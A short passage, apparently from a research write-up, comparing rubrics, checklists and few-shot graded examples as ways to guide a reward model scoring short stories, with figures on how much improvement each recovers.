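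Rubrics did less well in the same setting. A single rubric for all the stories, based on the expert's comments, recovered at most 35% of the possible improvement. Rubrics written for each prompt barely helped, whereas giving the reward model a few graded stories for each prompt recovered about 35%. Checklists had succeeded on prompts full of explicit requirements, but a story prompt contained only a topic of one to five words, which left little to put on a list. The butter question likewise doesn't specify which points the asker wants or in what order.
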